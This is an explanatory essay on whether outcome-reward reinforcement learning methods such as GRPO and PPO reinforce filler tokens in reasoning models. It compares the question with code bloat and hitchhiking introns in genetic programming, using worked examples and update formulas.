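# Reinforcement of filler tokens by correct final answers in language-model training

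## How one reward for a whole answer updates every token

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers often improve such models with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same problem several times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the model to make responses like the right ones more likely. A correct response gets only one mark, even if it is ten thousand words long, and the adjustment applies to every word in it, including any that did not contribute to the answer.

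One worry is that padding spreads simply because it appears alongside correct answers. Researchers who evolve computer programs by selection once proposed that introns, stretches of code that can be deleted without changing what the program does, spread the same way, by hitchhiking on useful code. Whether this explanation applies to language models depends on the details of the update rule.

### A small solved problem

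Take the problem "x² = 9; report the positive root", and imagine a weak model that gets it right half the time. One of its responses runs:

1. The task is to find a number whose square is 9.
2. The square roots of 9 are 3 and −3, and the positive one is 3.
3. Check: 3 × 3 = 9.
4. Answer: 3.

Line 1 restates the problem, line 2 does the work, and line 3 checks a result that is already right.

The model produces this text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The prompt together with everything generated up to some point is a prefix. Each prefix has a value, which Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, define as the probability that it leads to a correct answer. The probability is the current model's own: stop the response at that point, let the model finish it many times over, and count how often it ends up right. For the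 response above, suppose the prefix value is 0.5 for the bare prompt, still 0.5 after line 1, 1 after line 2 and 1 after line 3. (The numbers are invented, but they are the kind one would expect.)

A token or step is filler if, given the text before it, including it does not change the chance that the response ends in a correct answer. Here, lines 1 and 3 are filler, and line 2 is not.

Under this definition, a line is filler if it does not change the chance of a correct final answer, whatever the line looks like. If line 2 had ended with −3, checking whether the root was positive could have corrected the response, so that check would not be filler, even if it closely resembled line 3. A restatement that repeated the word "positive" would not be filler either if it made a weak model less likely to report −3. Even a line of correct algebra is filler if it leaves the chance of a correct answer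 unchanged.

A step can be necessary to the argument and still leave the prefix value unchanged, because the model was certain to write it sooner or later. The definition therefore covers more than "padding" in the everyday sense, and a count of steps that leave the prefix value unchanged may include steps the argument needs.

Such steps seem to be common. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) estimated prefix values by sampling continuations from intermediate points in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Most steps changed the estimated value little or not at all. In one example from the paper, only one step matters, and the model always finishes correctly after it. The models had 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, so the proportion may well differ in larger ones.

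### From a mark to an update

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training. An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole rollout, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero with outcome rewards. The company sampled 16 rollouts per question, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

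To turn rewards into changes in the model, trainers use a policy gradient, where "policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a chooser of actions. Here each action is the next token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual form:

update = average over sampled tokens of Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In this formula, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token aₜ after the prefix sₜ. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Aₜ is the advantage, a number that multiplies the gradient. A positive advantage makes the token more likely after that prefix, and a negative one makes it less likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so making "Check" more likely after line 2 lowers the total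 probability of the alternatives, which include going straight to the answer.

Aₜ therefore determines how much credit each token gets. The crudest choice is to set it to the reward itself, which raises the probability of every token in a correct rollout and leaves wrong rollouts alone. Trainers nearly always subtract a baseline first, an estimate of how well the model usually does on that prompt, because this makes the updates less noisy. Rollouts that score above the baseline then get a positive Aₜ, and those below it get a negative one.

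### Four rollouts of one problem

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and Singh and colleagues still describe it as widely used. For rollout i in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of rollout i receives this same number.

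Suppose the weak model produces four rollouts for x² = 9.

| Rollout | What it contains | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | restatement, correct root, second check, answer 3 | 1 | +1 |
| B | correct root, answer 3 | 1 | +1 |
| C | restatement, halves 9 instead of taking the root, answer 4.5 | 0 | −1 |
| D | picks −3, checks that (−3) × (−3) = 9, answer −3 | 0 | −1 |

When two of four rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for k correct rollouts out of G as √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √4/4, or 0.5. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

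In rollout A, every token receives +1, including those in the line that finds the root, the later line that checks it by multiplying 3 by 3, and the restatement. They all receive the same value because the rule uses only the final mark. This value multiplies each token's gradient, and the gradients differ, so the resulting changes in probability may differ too. Rollout D also contains a check, which passes but doesn't help, and the check's tokens receive −1.

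The size of a rollout's advantage depends on how the other rollouts in its group scored. If only A had been correct, its tokens would have received about +1.73 and those of the three failures about −0.58. With three correct rollouts, each success would have received about +0.58 and the one failure about −1.73. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero, and this prompt would not have reinforced the second check. The same is true of any problem the model always solves, whether or not its answers are padded. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous.

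Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that GRPO's advantage does not depend on a token's position in the rollout if the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted. They conclude that in a successful rollout even "irrelevant preamble and filler" gets the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem.

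Two other parts of the loss do not change this uniformity. One is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which does not depend on the reward. The other is length normalisation, which divides a rollout's loss by its number of tokens. This shrinks the push on each token of a long rollout, but by the same factor for all of them. *DeepSeekMath* includes length normalisation in the GRPO objective, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found it in several popular PPO programs as well.

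### PPO and its critic

GRPO is a simplification of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed for tasks such as simulated robots and Atari games. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far one update can usefully go. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a set band in the direction the advantage favours, say past 1.2 for a positive advantage, moving it further does not improve the objective. GRPO inherited this clipping, which limits the size of an update but does not determine which tokens should be updated.

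PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, also called a value network: a second learned model that predicts the prefix value at every token. Trainers fit it by squared error, moving its predictions towards the rewards that rollouts actually earn. With a critic, the advantage can vary inside a rollout. The standard recipe is generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Without discounting of later rewards it reads

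Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V is the critic's prediction and rₜ is the reward at token t, which under an outcome reward is zero except at the end. Before the end, δₜ is therefore the change in the predicted chance of success when token t is added. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count toward a token's advantage. At λ = 0, the advantage includes only the token's own change. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage becomes the final reward minus V(sₜ), the predicted chance of success just before the token.

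Rollout A shows the difference when we treat each line as a single step and give the critic the true prefix values from earlier (0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1).

| Step in rollout A | GRPO | Perfect critic, λ = 0 | Perfect critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Finding the root | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Second check | +1 | 0 | 0 |

With a perfect critic and λ = 0, only the line that solved the problem gets credit. At λ = 1, the restatement also gets credit because the rollout later succeeded, and it would have received −0.5 if the rollout had failed. The second check gets zero in both columns because success was already certain when it began.

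In practice, the critic is always imperfect. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that long reasoning is especially hard for it because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, which makes a partial response a poor guide to the final reward. The paper also reports that on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly caught up with λ = 1. This may be because at 0.95, the gap between the final reward and the critic's last prediction reaches a token a hundred places earlier with a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. The critic's own predictions, right or wrong, supply nearly all the rest of that token's training signal. Setting λ to 1 gives every token the full weight of the final reward, whether or not the answer needed that token.

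### Three claims about filler

People who say that training "rewards filler" may mean any of three things:

1. Filler receives positive updates in successful rollouts.
2. Filler is reinforced on average, over all the rollouts that the model samples.
3. Filler grows during training without helping the model to answer correctly.

For GRPO with an outcome reward, the claim about successful rollouts follows from the algorithm's definition whenever the group contains at least one failure. The claim can be false when training uses a critic, as the second check in rollout A shows.

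Filler that is reinforced in one successful rollout may not be reinforced on average, because models also write filler in failed ones. Rollout C contains a restatement and rollout D contains a useless check, and both rollouts have a multiplier of −1. Whether training makes a second check more likely depends on the sum of the pushes from all the rollouts in which the model might have written one, each weighted by how often it occurs. Mishra and colleagues follow their theorem with the claim that GRPO reinforces whole sequences indiscriminately, but Pang and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that training on outcomes alone implicitly gives more credit to more effective ways of reasoning, even without rewards for individual steps.

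Showing that filler grows without benefit over a training run takes two measurements, one showing that the amount of filler rose and another showing that the model would have done as well without the increase. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) presents a theorem that overthinking (reasoning far beyond what the problem needs) is the unique optimal behaviour when the reward ignores length. But a real run stops long before any optimum, so the theorem doesn't establish whether training moves in that direction, or how fast. A rising word count isn't enough evidence either. R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training, but its accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same run, and some of the added text may have been work that the problems required.

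## Junk code in evolved programs and the hitchhiking hypothesis

By the early 1990s, program growth without benefit was a known problem in genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs. A run starts with a population of random programs, typically a few hundred, and each gets a fitness score for how well it does some task. Fitter programs are more likely to be selected as parents. In tournament selection, for instance, the fittest of a few randomly picked programs becomes a parent. Crossover makes a child by replacing a randomly chosen piece of one parent with a randomly chosen piece of another. The children replace the old population, and the cycle repeats.

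Most of these programs take the form of trees. Each branching point is an operation, and the branches below it supply its inputs. This one computes x²:

```
          +
        /   \
      ×       ×
     / \     / \
    x   x   0   −
               / \
              x   7
```

The left branch multiplies x by x. The right branch multiplies x − 7 by zero, so it adds nothing. The program needs only three of the tree's nine nodes (operations, variables and numbers). The other six, the plus sign and the whole right branch, are an intron, because the program still computes x² without them.

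Any expression could replace x − 7 without affecting the result, and researchers call code in such a position inviable. Deleting the zero along with the rest of the branch also leaves the result unchanged, but changing only the zero can alter it. Replacing it with 1, for example, makes the program compute x² + x − 7.

Evolved programs accumulate junk code. Practitioners call this bloat, meaning growth in size without a matching improvement in fitness. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) bred program trees for a small logic problem in which two address bits select one of four data bits. Some runs lasted up to 100,000 generations, and a few programs grew to more than a hundred million nodes. He stopped the other runs when a tree reached a million nodes. One of these runs reached that limit after 5,355 generations, and the code that could affect the output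 averaged about 497 nodes.

### Riding along with useful code

The idea of hitchhiking came from genetic algorithms, an older technique that breeds strings of bits. Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, suggested that it might also explain bloat. He argued that when a useful piece of code sits inside larger pieces that do nothing more than it does, crossover that passes on the useful piece intact will, more often than not, pass on some of the surrounding code too.

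The example tree shows why. Suppose crossover copies a random branch of it into another program. Only two branches contain x × x whole: x × x itself and the entire tree. Adding zero to the tree and then multiplying by 1 wraps it in two more layers that do nothing. Four branches now contain x × x, and three of them also contain junk. If x × x improves the receiving program, selection favours that program regardless of any junk copied in the same branch.

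Tackett also explained why hitchhikers are hard to spot. A natural way to judge a piece of code is by the average fitness of all the programs that contain it. In an invented example, suppose a useless piece first appears in a program with a fitness of 0.5, when the population's average is 0.2. The piece's average is then 0.5, so it looks excellent. If crossover later carries it into three other programs, with fitnesses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, its average drops to 0.25. Tackett expected a hitchhiker's average to fall this way as it spreads among mediocre programs, while a piece that truly helps would keep its high score. He added that useful pieces that appear very early are less likely to be hitchhikers, since there are no fit programs yet to carry them.

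Lee Altenberg, a theorist whose ideas about breeding influenced Tackett's work, discussed the same hypothesis in 1994. In his account, any junk attached to the useful piece multiplies along with it.

### Other reasons for programs to grow

Andrew Singleton had proposed a different explanation, which Tackett calls the defence against crossover. Most crossovers damage a program because they replace code that matters, but replacing junk does no harm. In the example tree, three of the nine nodes are inviable, so a cut at a random node has at least a one in three chance of being harmless. If the inviable part grew to 94 nodes and the other six stayed the same, the chance would be at least 94%. Programs with more junk would have more undamaged children, and junk would spread because of this indirect benefit.

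Trees do develop this protection. In one of Langdon's runs, every program in the population had reached the maximum fitness by generation 312. Over the next 500 generations, 99.6% of children had changes only beneath a constant, a branch whose output is the same on every test. Such changes rarely lowered fitness.

Altenberg objected that junk gains from shielding useful code only if the two stay together afterwards, and crossover keeps separating them. He considered hitchhiking mechanistically sound. It requires the junk and the useful code to be together only when crossover copies a piece containing both. His objection to the defence theory may be weaker for trees, though. Whatever replaces x − 7 in the example will still be multiplied by zero, so the shield survives even when its contents change.

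According to Tackett, Altenberg conjectured that junk code is neutral, neither helping nor harming a program, and that programs grow because of an asymmetry in crossover. A program can always get longer but cannot shrink below a single node, so sizes that change at random would tend to drift upward. On this view, bloat should appear even if selection ignores fitness.

Feverati and Musso (2007), in *An evolutionary model with Turing machines*, summarise two further explanations, one of which is removal bias. A deletion that starts in the junk is harmless only if it stays within the junk, whereas an insertion there is harmless at any size. In the example, crossover can safely remove at most the three nodes of x − 7, but it can replace them with a thousand. Selection eliminates programs that lost too much code but keeps those that gained a lot, so the average size rises.

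The other explanation is that there are far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour. The inviable part of the example contains one operation, and a tree with one two-input operation has only one possible shape. A tree with five such operations has 42 possible shapes, and a tree with ten has 16,796, before counting the choice of symbols. Once improvements become rare, a population that drifts among equally fit programs will mostly come across longer ones.

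### Tests with and without selection

Tackett's evidence came from an artificial task in which programs earned credit for containing certain expressions. Some of the available functions did nothing, so programs could contain plenty of junk. He compared six breeding policies, with 20 runs of each. Each policy chose parents at random or by one of two kinds of tournament, then combined them by either ordinary crossover or brood recombination. Brood recombination produces ten offspring from each mating and keeps the best two according to a partial version of the fitness test.

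Over the first two or three generations, average tree size grew in proportion to the strength of selection. After that, a depth limit restricted growth, as did the task, in which a perfect program could contain nothing extra. Only the combination of random parents and ordinary crossover produced no growth. This is evidence against Altenberg's conjecture, which implies growth without any selection. Langdon's much longer runs also count against it. When he switched selection off, average size rose and fell like a random walk, and once a population contained only small trees, it never recovered.

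Tackett also thought he had refuted the explanation that programs grow to protect themselves from crossover. Brood recombination discards most of the children that crossover has damaged, so programs should need less protection and grow more slowly, but they grew faster. However, keeping two offspring out of ten is itself a form of selection, and Tackett had found that stronger selection goes with faster growth. The extra selection could have hidden the effect of a reduced need for protection.

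The result also does not single out hitchhiking, because other explanations require selection too. In the removal bias explanation, selection eliminates the programs that lost too much code. In the counting explanation, it keeps the population among fit programs. Tackett's experiment made one rival explanation unlikely but left several others possible, and he wrote only that bloat "may be tied to" hitchhiking.

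### Taking the junk away

If introns drive growth, whether as passengers or as protection, then interfering with them should stop it. Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, used explicitly defined introns, which are inert pieces that the experimenter inserts into programs. Because their location is known, they are easier to study and remove. Removing introns slowed growth but did not end it, so they contributed to bloat in these experiments but were not its only cause.

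In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) identified inviable code and prevented crossover from choosing points inside it, so that this code could no longer propagate. The trees grew more, although they should have grown less if inviable code caused bloat. Luke concluded that the build-up of inviable code is a symptom of tree growth rather than its cause, since bigger trees have more room for it.

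His experiment restricted only the spread of inviable code, like the x − 7 in the example. Code that one can delete but not safely alter, like the zero, could still spread, and some of it may have hitchhiked. But the hypothesis should cover inviable code too, and it doesn't explain why growth would speed up when that code stops spreading.

*Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) offers an alternative explanation of program growth that does not depend on introns. Crossover near the root of a tree replaces a large part of the program and usually ruins it, while crossover far from the root replaces a small part and is less likely to hurt the child's chances of survival. The surviving children are therefore disproportionately those that lost only a small piece. The size of the piece they received was not restricted in the same way, so they tend to be larger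 than their parents. Larger trees also have more points far from the root, which gives the next generation of large trees the same advantage. This resembles removal bias, except that the small piece removed does not have to be junk.

By generation 312 of Langdon's runs, the whole population had reached maximum fitness, so junk code had little left to hitchhike on. Yet the trees kept growing over thousands of generations, though with long stretches in which they shrank. Langdon traced the growth to the few unfit children that crossover still produced. Of these, 90% had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. They were small themselves and never bred, so their removal raised the average size. Large trees had an advantage because crossover damaged them less often, which fits the defence theory better than hitchhiking.

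He also counted the complete solutions in each tree, meaning branches that would have earned full marks by themselves. The average stayed close to one for several thousand generations. If useful code had been multiplying inside programs, as Altenberg's version of hitchhiking describes, one might have expected a higher average. But the count covers only complete solutions, so smaller useful pieces could have multiplied without raising it.

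### Junk without crossover

Crossover complicates all of these tests because it both spreads junk and causes the damage that junk might absorb. Feverati and Musso worked without crossover, evolving populations of 300 Turing machines, simple abstract computers whose programs consist of numbered states. From time to time a machine gained a new state, which did nothing until a mutation connected it to the rest. The faster machines gained states, the higher the best fitness tended to be. Feverati and Musso suggest that a large reserve of inactive code is a long-term advantage, because mutations can rework it harmlessly before it comes into use. Because they set the rate of growth themselves, their model cannot explain why programs bloat.

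Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, came closer to isolating the question. He simulated agents that forage on a grid, each controlled by a list of up to 27 instructions. A child receives a copy of its parent's program. In the relevant run, each copy had a 1 in 30 chance of a single mutation, reproduction required no resources, and an agent could carry out only two instructions before it died.

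At first the two-instruction program "XM" (reproduce, then move) took over. After 20,000 generations, longer and longer programs appeared and quickly displaced it. They executed the same two instructions and never ran the rest of their code.

The extra code helped because each program mutated at most once, with one instruction changed, deleted or added at a random place. Every change or deletion in a two-instruction program hits an instruction that matters, but only 2 in 27 do in a program of 27. Stevenson then reran the simulation, applying the chance of mutation to each instruction separately. The first two instructions now had the same chance of mutating however much code followed them, and the longer programs lost their advantage. The paper shows one representative run of each version, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how reliably it operates.

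The second version is more informative about hitchhiking. Every child inherited its parent's whole program, with no crossover to separate junk from useful code, so any junk in a successful program was always copied along with it. Even so, the longer programs did not gain on the short one, because it had the same useful code without the junk and did equally well. In other settings, where agents did have to execute the extra instructions, the junk used up scarce running time, and programs without it outcompeted those with it.

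Hitchhiking is therefore a good explanation of how junk gets copied but a poor explanation of why programs keep growing. A useless piece of code in an unusually good program can spread widely as that program's descendants take over. But once the same useful code also exists with less junk attached, hitchhiking alone gives the longer version no advantage. Continued growth needs something that favours length. In Stevenson's simulation this was protection from mutation, while Luke's experiments with trees suggest it is the small size of the pieces that surviving programs lose. In either case, showing that junk will keep spreading requires comparing how successful programs with and without it are doing. The same comparison matters for a filler token in a correct answer.

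## What the update does, on average, to a token that changes nothing

In the group of four rollouts for x² = 9, rollouts A and B were both correct and received the same advantage, but A checked its answer a second time and B stopped. A's update makes a second check more likely after the line that gives the root, while B's makes it less likely by making stopping more likely. The formula for the update shows how these effects balance on average.

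### Adding up the pushes

Fix a prefix s and let the model sample its next token a. It picks a with probability π(a | s), and the update then contains the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) multiplied by the rollout's advantage A. On average, the update at s is

Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) × E[A | s, a]

where E[A | s, a] is the mean advantage of rollouts that continue from s with a. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so π × ∇ log π is simply ∇π. Take the crudest advantage first, the reward itself. Its mean is the chance of success once the model has written a, usually written Q(s, a), and the sum becomes

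Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the sum of this expression over all prefixes, weighted by how often the model reaches each one, equals the gradient of the expected reward. This result is called the policy gradient theorem.

Suppose every possible next token leads to success with the same probability q. Then q factors out of the sum, leaving q × Σₐ ∇π(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero, and the expected update at s is zero.

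Williams (1992) used the same zero sum to prove the results in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. One of his theorems covers a learner that receives a single reward at the end of each episode, as a language model trained on outcomes does. The zero sum also explains why trainers may subtract a baseline. Any baseline that depends only on the prefix is multiplied by this zero sum, so it changes how noisy the updates are without changing their average. Mishra and colleagues, who wrote that GRPO reinforces filler equally with the step that solved the problem, rely on this identity in their derivation of the method.

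GRPO violates one of Williams's conditions, that the baseline not depend on the sampled choice, because its group mean includes the rollout's own reward. This is harmless for filler because if choosing token a does not change the chance of a reward, it also does not change the distribution of the group's mean and standard deviation, so E[A | s, a] is still the same for every a.

The assumption that all next tokens are equally good is also stronger than necessary. A language model computes a score for each possible token, its logit, and raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. When the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, the average push on the logit of token a is

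π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the prefix value before the token. A token that does better than the model's usual continuation goes up, and one that does worse goes down. A token that leaves the prefix value unchanged, which is what filler means here, gets no average push on its logit. Its probability can still shift if its competitors' logits move. When training makes a blunder less likely, for instance, filler takes up some of the freed probability.

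The same formula applies to steps that do harm. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) reports an analysis of 13,737 spans of reasoning, in which *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) classes 3.5% as distractors because removing them made the right answer more probable. The paper takes this as a sign that uniform credit "actively reinforces harmful content". That is true within a successful rollout. On average, though, a step that lowers the chance of success below V(s) gets a negative push, because the model fails more often after writing it. (Masking a span while keeping the later text also answers a slightly different question from what would have happened if the model had written something else.)

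### When checks and correct answers go together

Filler may still be strongly correlated with success across rollouts. In the following hypothetical example, the model starts a problem either correctly or with a mistake, and a check never affects the outcome.

| | Sound start | Faulty start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of writing a check | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of success, with or without a check | 90% | 10% |

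Of 100 rollouts, 50 contain a check. Forty of these began soundly, and 36 of those are correct. The other ten began with a mistake, and one of those is correct. So 37 of the 50, or 74%, are correct. The same calculation gives 26% for the rollouts without a check.

This correlation does not affect the average update for checking, because the sum runs over the alternatives at one prefix. The model succeeds 90% of the time after a sound start and 10% of the time after a faulty one, whether or not it checks, so the upward and downward pushes on the probability of checking cancel in both cases.

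Training does reinforce the sound start. Suppose it becomes nine times as common as the faulty one. Checks then appear in 74% of rollouts instead of 50%, although the model is no more inclined to check after either kind of start. This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, and even if every rollout began soundly, no more than 80% would contain a check. Showing that training has made a model more inclined to write filler therefore requires comparing it before and after training at the same prefixes, because a count over whole responses mixes a change in that inclination with a change in how often each start occurs.

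*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes redundant tokens as directly associated with low accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if correct answers were reinforcing filler. But a hard problem or an early mistake could easily produce both a rambling response and a wrong answer, in which case cutting the redundant tokens would not fix the answer.

A training method that uses such correlations as credit can introduce the bias that the plain update avoids. KTAE, for example, adjusts each token's advantage by how strongly the token is associated with correct answers. In the table's example, such an adjustment could give checks credit for the sound starts that precede them. Tackett's measure of a piece of code, the average fitness of the programs that contain it, had the same flaw. KTAE may still improve accuracy. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for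 Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 59.0 with KTAE and 57.3 with plain GRPO, though these scores do not measure the effect on filler.

### Check again or stop

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the pushes cancel even when every rollout succeeds. The model has found the root of x² = 9. It checks again with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, and its answer will be right in both cases. With only two options, a single logit, that of checking, is enough to describe the choice. Williams gives the rule for this situation: the logit changes by

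step size × advantage × (y − p)

where p is the probability of checking, and y is 1 if the model checked and 0 if it stopped. Let the step size times the advantage be 0.1.

| What the model does | Probability | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Checks again | 0.7 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = +0.03 |
| Stops | 0.3 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.07 |

The average change is 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021 − 0.021 = 0. The changes from successful rollouts that stopped cancel those from successful rollouts that checked, and failed rollouts contribute nothing to this cancellation.

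The more common option gets more pushes, but each one is smaller. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) argues that a recurring form of correct solution collects more positive credit under GRPO simply because it turns up more often. This is true of the sum of advantages. Among ten successful rollouts, seven that check receive more than twice the total advantage of three that stop. But seven pushes of 0.03 and three of 0.07 both add up to 0.21, so checking gets more of the credit without getting more of the movement.

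### Drift without a direction

A real run will not have exactly seven checks in every ten rollouts, and the imbalances accumulate. In the example, a single change has a variance of 0.1² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0021, or a standard deviation of about 0.046. If we treat the probability as fixed at 0.7, the total change after 400 independent updates has a standard deviation √400 = 20 times as large, about 0.92.

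The logit starts at ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. One standard deviation either way takes it to −0.07 or 1.76, a checking probability of 48% or 85%. About two thirds of runs would end in that range. Two runs that differ only in their random seed could therefore end with quite different checking rates, and a rise in one run would not be evidence that training tends to increase checking.

In reality, the probability changes with the logit, and so do the sizes of the pushes. At 0.9 they would be +0.01 and −0.09, which still average zero. The drift can nevertheless make the choice more one-sided. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-option choice under rewards that carry no information. They found that, to a good approximation, the entropy of the choice (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability) falls on average as long as neither option's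 probability exceeds 0.824, and tends to rise beyond that point. Williams describes an older learning rule that applies the same kind of step to the probability itself and eventually settles permanently on one option, occasionally the worse one. If two options were equally good and the probability of checking started at 0.7, the rule would settle on checking in 70% of runs.

Larger batches shrink the drift because the random imbalances partly average out before the model changes. If each of the 400 updates averaged 100 such decisions at the same step size, the final standard deviation would fall by a factor of √100, from 0.92 to 0.09. The same two-thirds range would then run from 68% to 72%. A better baseline would shrink the drift further. A perfect critic would eliminate it by giving the second check an advantage of zero. GRPO cannot do this because it uses a single baseline for the whole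 rollout.

### Credit that belongs to other tokens

Li and colleagues have a name for the noise that a shared advantage adds: aliased credit. In an appendix they suppose that the advantage of a rollout is a sum of contributions from its tokens, A = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T. GRPO multiplies the gradient of token t by the whole sum, so the token's update has two parts:

A × ∇ log πₜ = aₜ × ∇ log πₜ + (all the other contributions) × ∇ log πₜ

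The first part is information about token t, and the second is aliased credit. A filler token contributes nothing, so its entire push is aliased credit. In a long response, the total varies far more than any single contribution. If 100 tokens made independent contributions with equal variance, 99% of the variance in each token's multiplier would come from the other 99 tokens.

Li and colleagues leave the contributions abstract, but a natural choice is to let aₜ be the change in prefix value when the model writes token t. In rollout A, these changes add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the starting value. With this definition, aliased credit has no bias. Contributions from earlier tokens are fixed by the time the model chooses token t, so they act as a baseline. Contributions from later tokens average zero whichever token the model chose, because the prefix value already accounts for how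 the model does on average from that point.

To remedy this, they estimate how much each token influences the final answer by blanking it out and measuring how much the model's distribution over answers shifts. They then lower the multiplier of tokens with little influence and raise that of the others. If a filler token's multiplier shrinks to a tenth, the mean square of its push shrinks to a hundredth. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, apply the same argument to models that reason about images, damping the tokens whose probabilities hardly depend on the image. But the tokens in a line of arithmetic may hardly depend on the image and still determine the answer, so not all the damped tokens are filler.

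The experiments support the idea only partly. On a general 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues report an average of 51.3 across five mathematics benchmarks for GRPO and 53.7 for their more compute-intensive method. A control that gave every token a random weight between 0 and 1 scored 51.1, so the gain depends on which tokens get more credit, not on uneven credit alone. But a setting that suppressed low-influence tokens without boosting the rest scored 70.1 on MATH problems, against 75.8 for plain GRPO. If noise on unimportant tokens had been the main problem, suppression alone should have helped. Some of the gain may come from greater emphasis on the important tokens, which changes the average update as well as its noise.

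Singh and colleagues measured the effect of noise more directly. They credited each segment of a response with the change in its estimated prefix value, then compared the gradient efficiency of the resulting update with that of GRPO's. Gradient efficiency is higher when an update points towards higher accuracy and lower when the update is noisy. The segment-level update was 1.56 times as efficient. This difference includes the noise on all tokens, useful and useless, so it is an upper limit on how much efficiency could be lost to filler alone in that setting.

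### What upsets the balance

The cancellation holds only if training treats checking and stopping alike except for the reward, and if the model can change its behaviour at one prefix without changing it at others. Common training recipes violate the first condition in several ways.

One is the weight that length normalisation gives each rollout. If a second check lengthens a response from 100 tokens to 125, its push shrinks by a fifth relative to that of a response that stopped. In the two-choice example, the push of +0.03 becomes +0.024, and the average falls from zero to about −0.004, which disfavours the check. In failed rollouts, the same weighting favours the check.

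Clipping matters when trainers take several steps on one batch. Suppose the model checks with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops, and the clipping limit is a ratio of 1.2. A successful rollout that stopped can raise the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.12 before clipping cuts off its contribution to the update. For a successful rollout that checked, the limit would be 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never applies. Clipping therefore favours the more common option. The bias reverses when advantages are negative, but nearly all of them are positive after the root of x² = 9 has appeared.

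Chen and colleagues tested this on a whole model by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flips. No token could affect the reward, so every token was effectively filler. A standard first-order formula predicts that entropy stays constant under such rewards. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The rewards were equally uninformative in both cases, so the difference came from clipping. Chen and colleagues did not count checks or restatements, and the result establishes only that clipping can systematically shift a model's choices when rewards are random. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one step per batch with no clipping.

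The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, can have a similar effect. An optimizer that used only the sign of each push would move towards the check seven times in ten and away from it three times. Adam, which Singh and colleagues used, divides each parameter's push by a running average of its recent size. This distorts the pushes much less, and large batches reduce the distortion further by making the averaged pushes more symmetrical.

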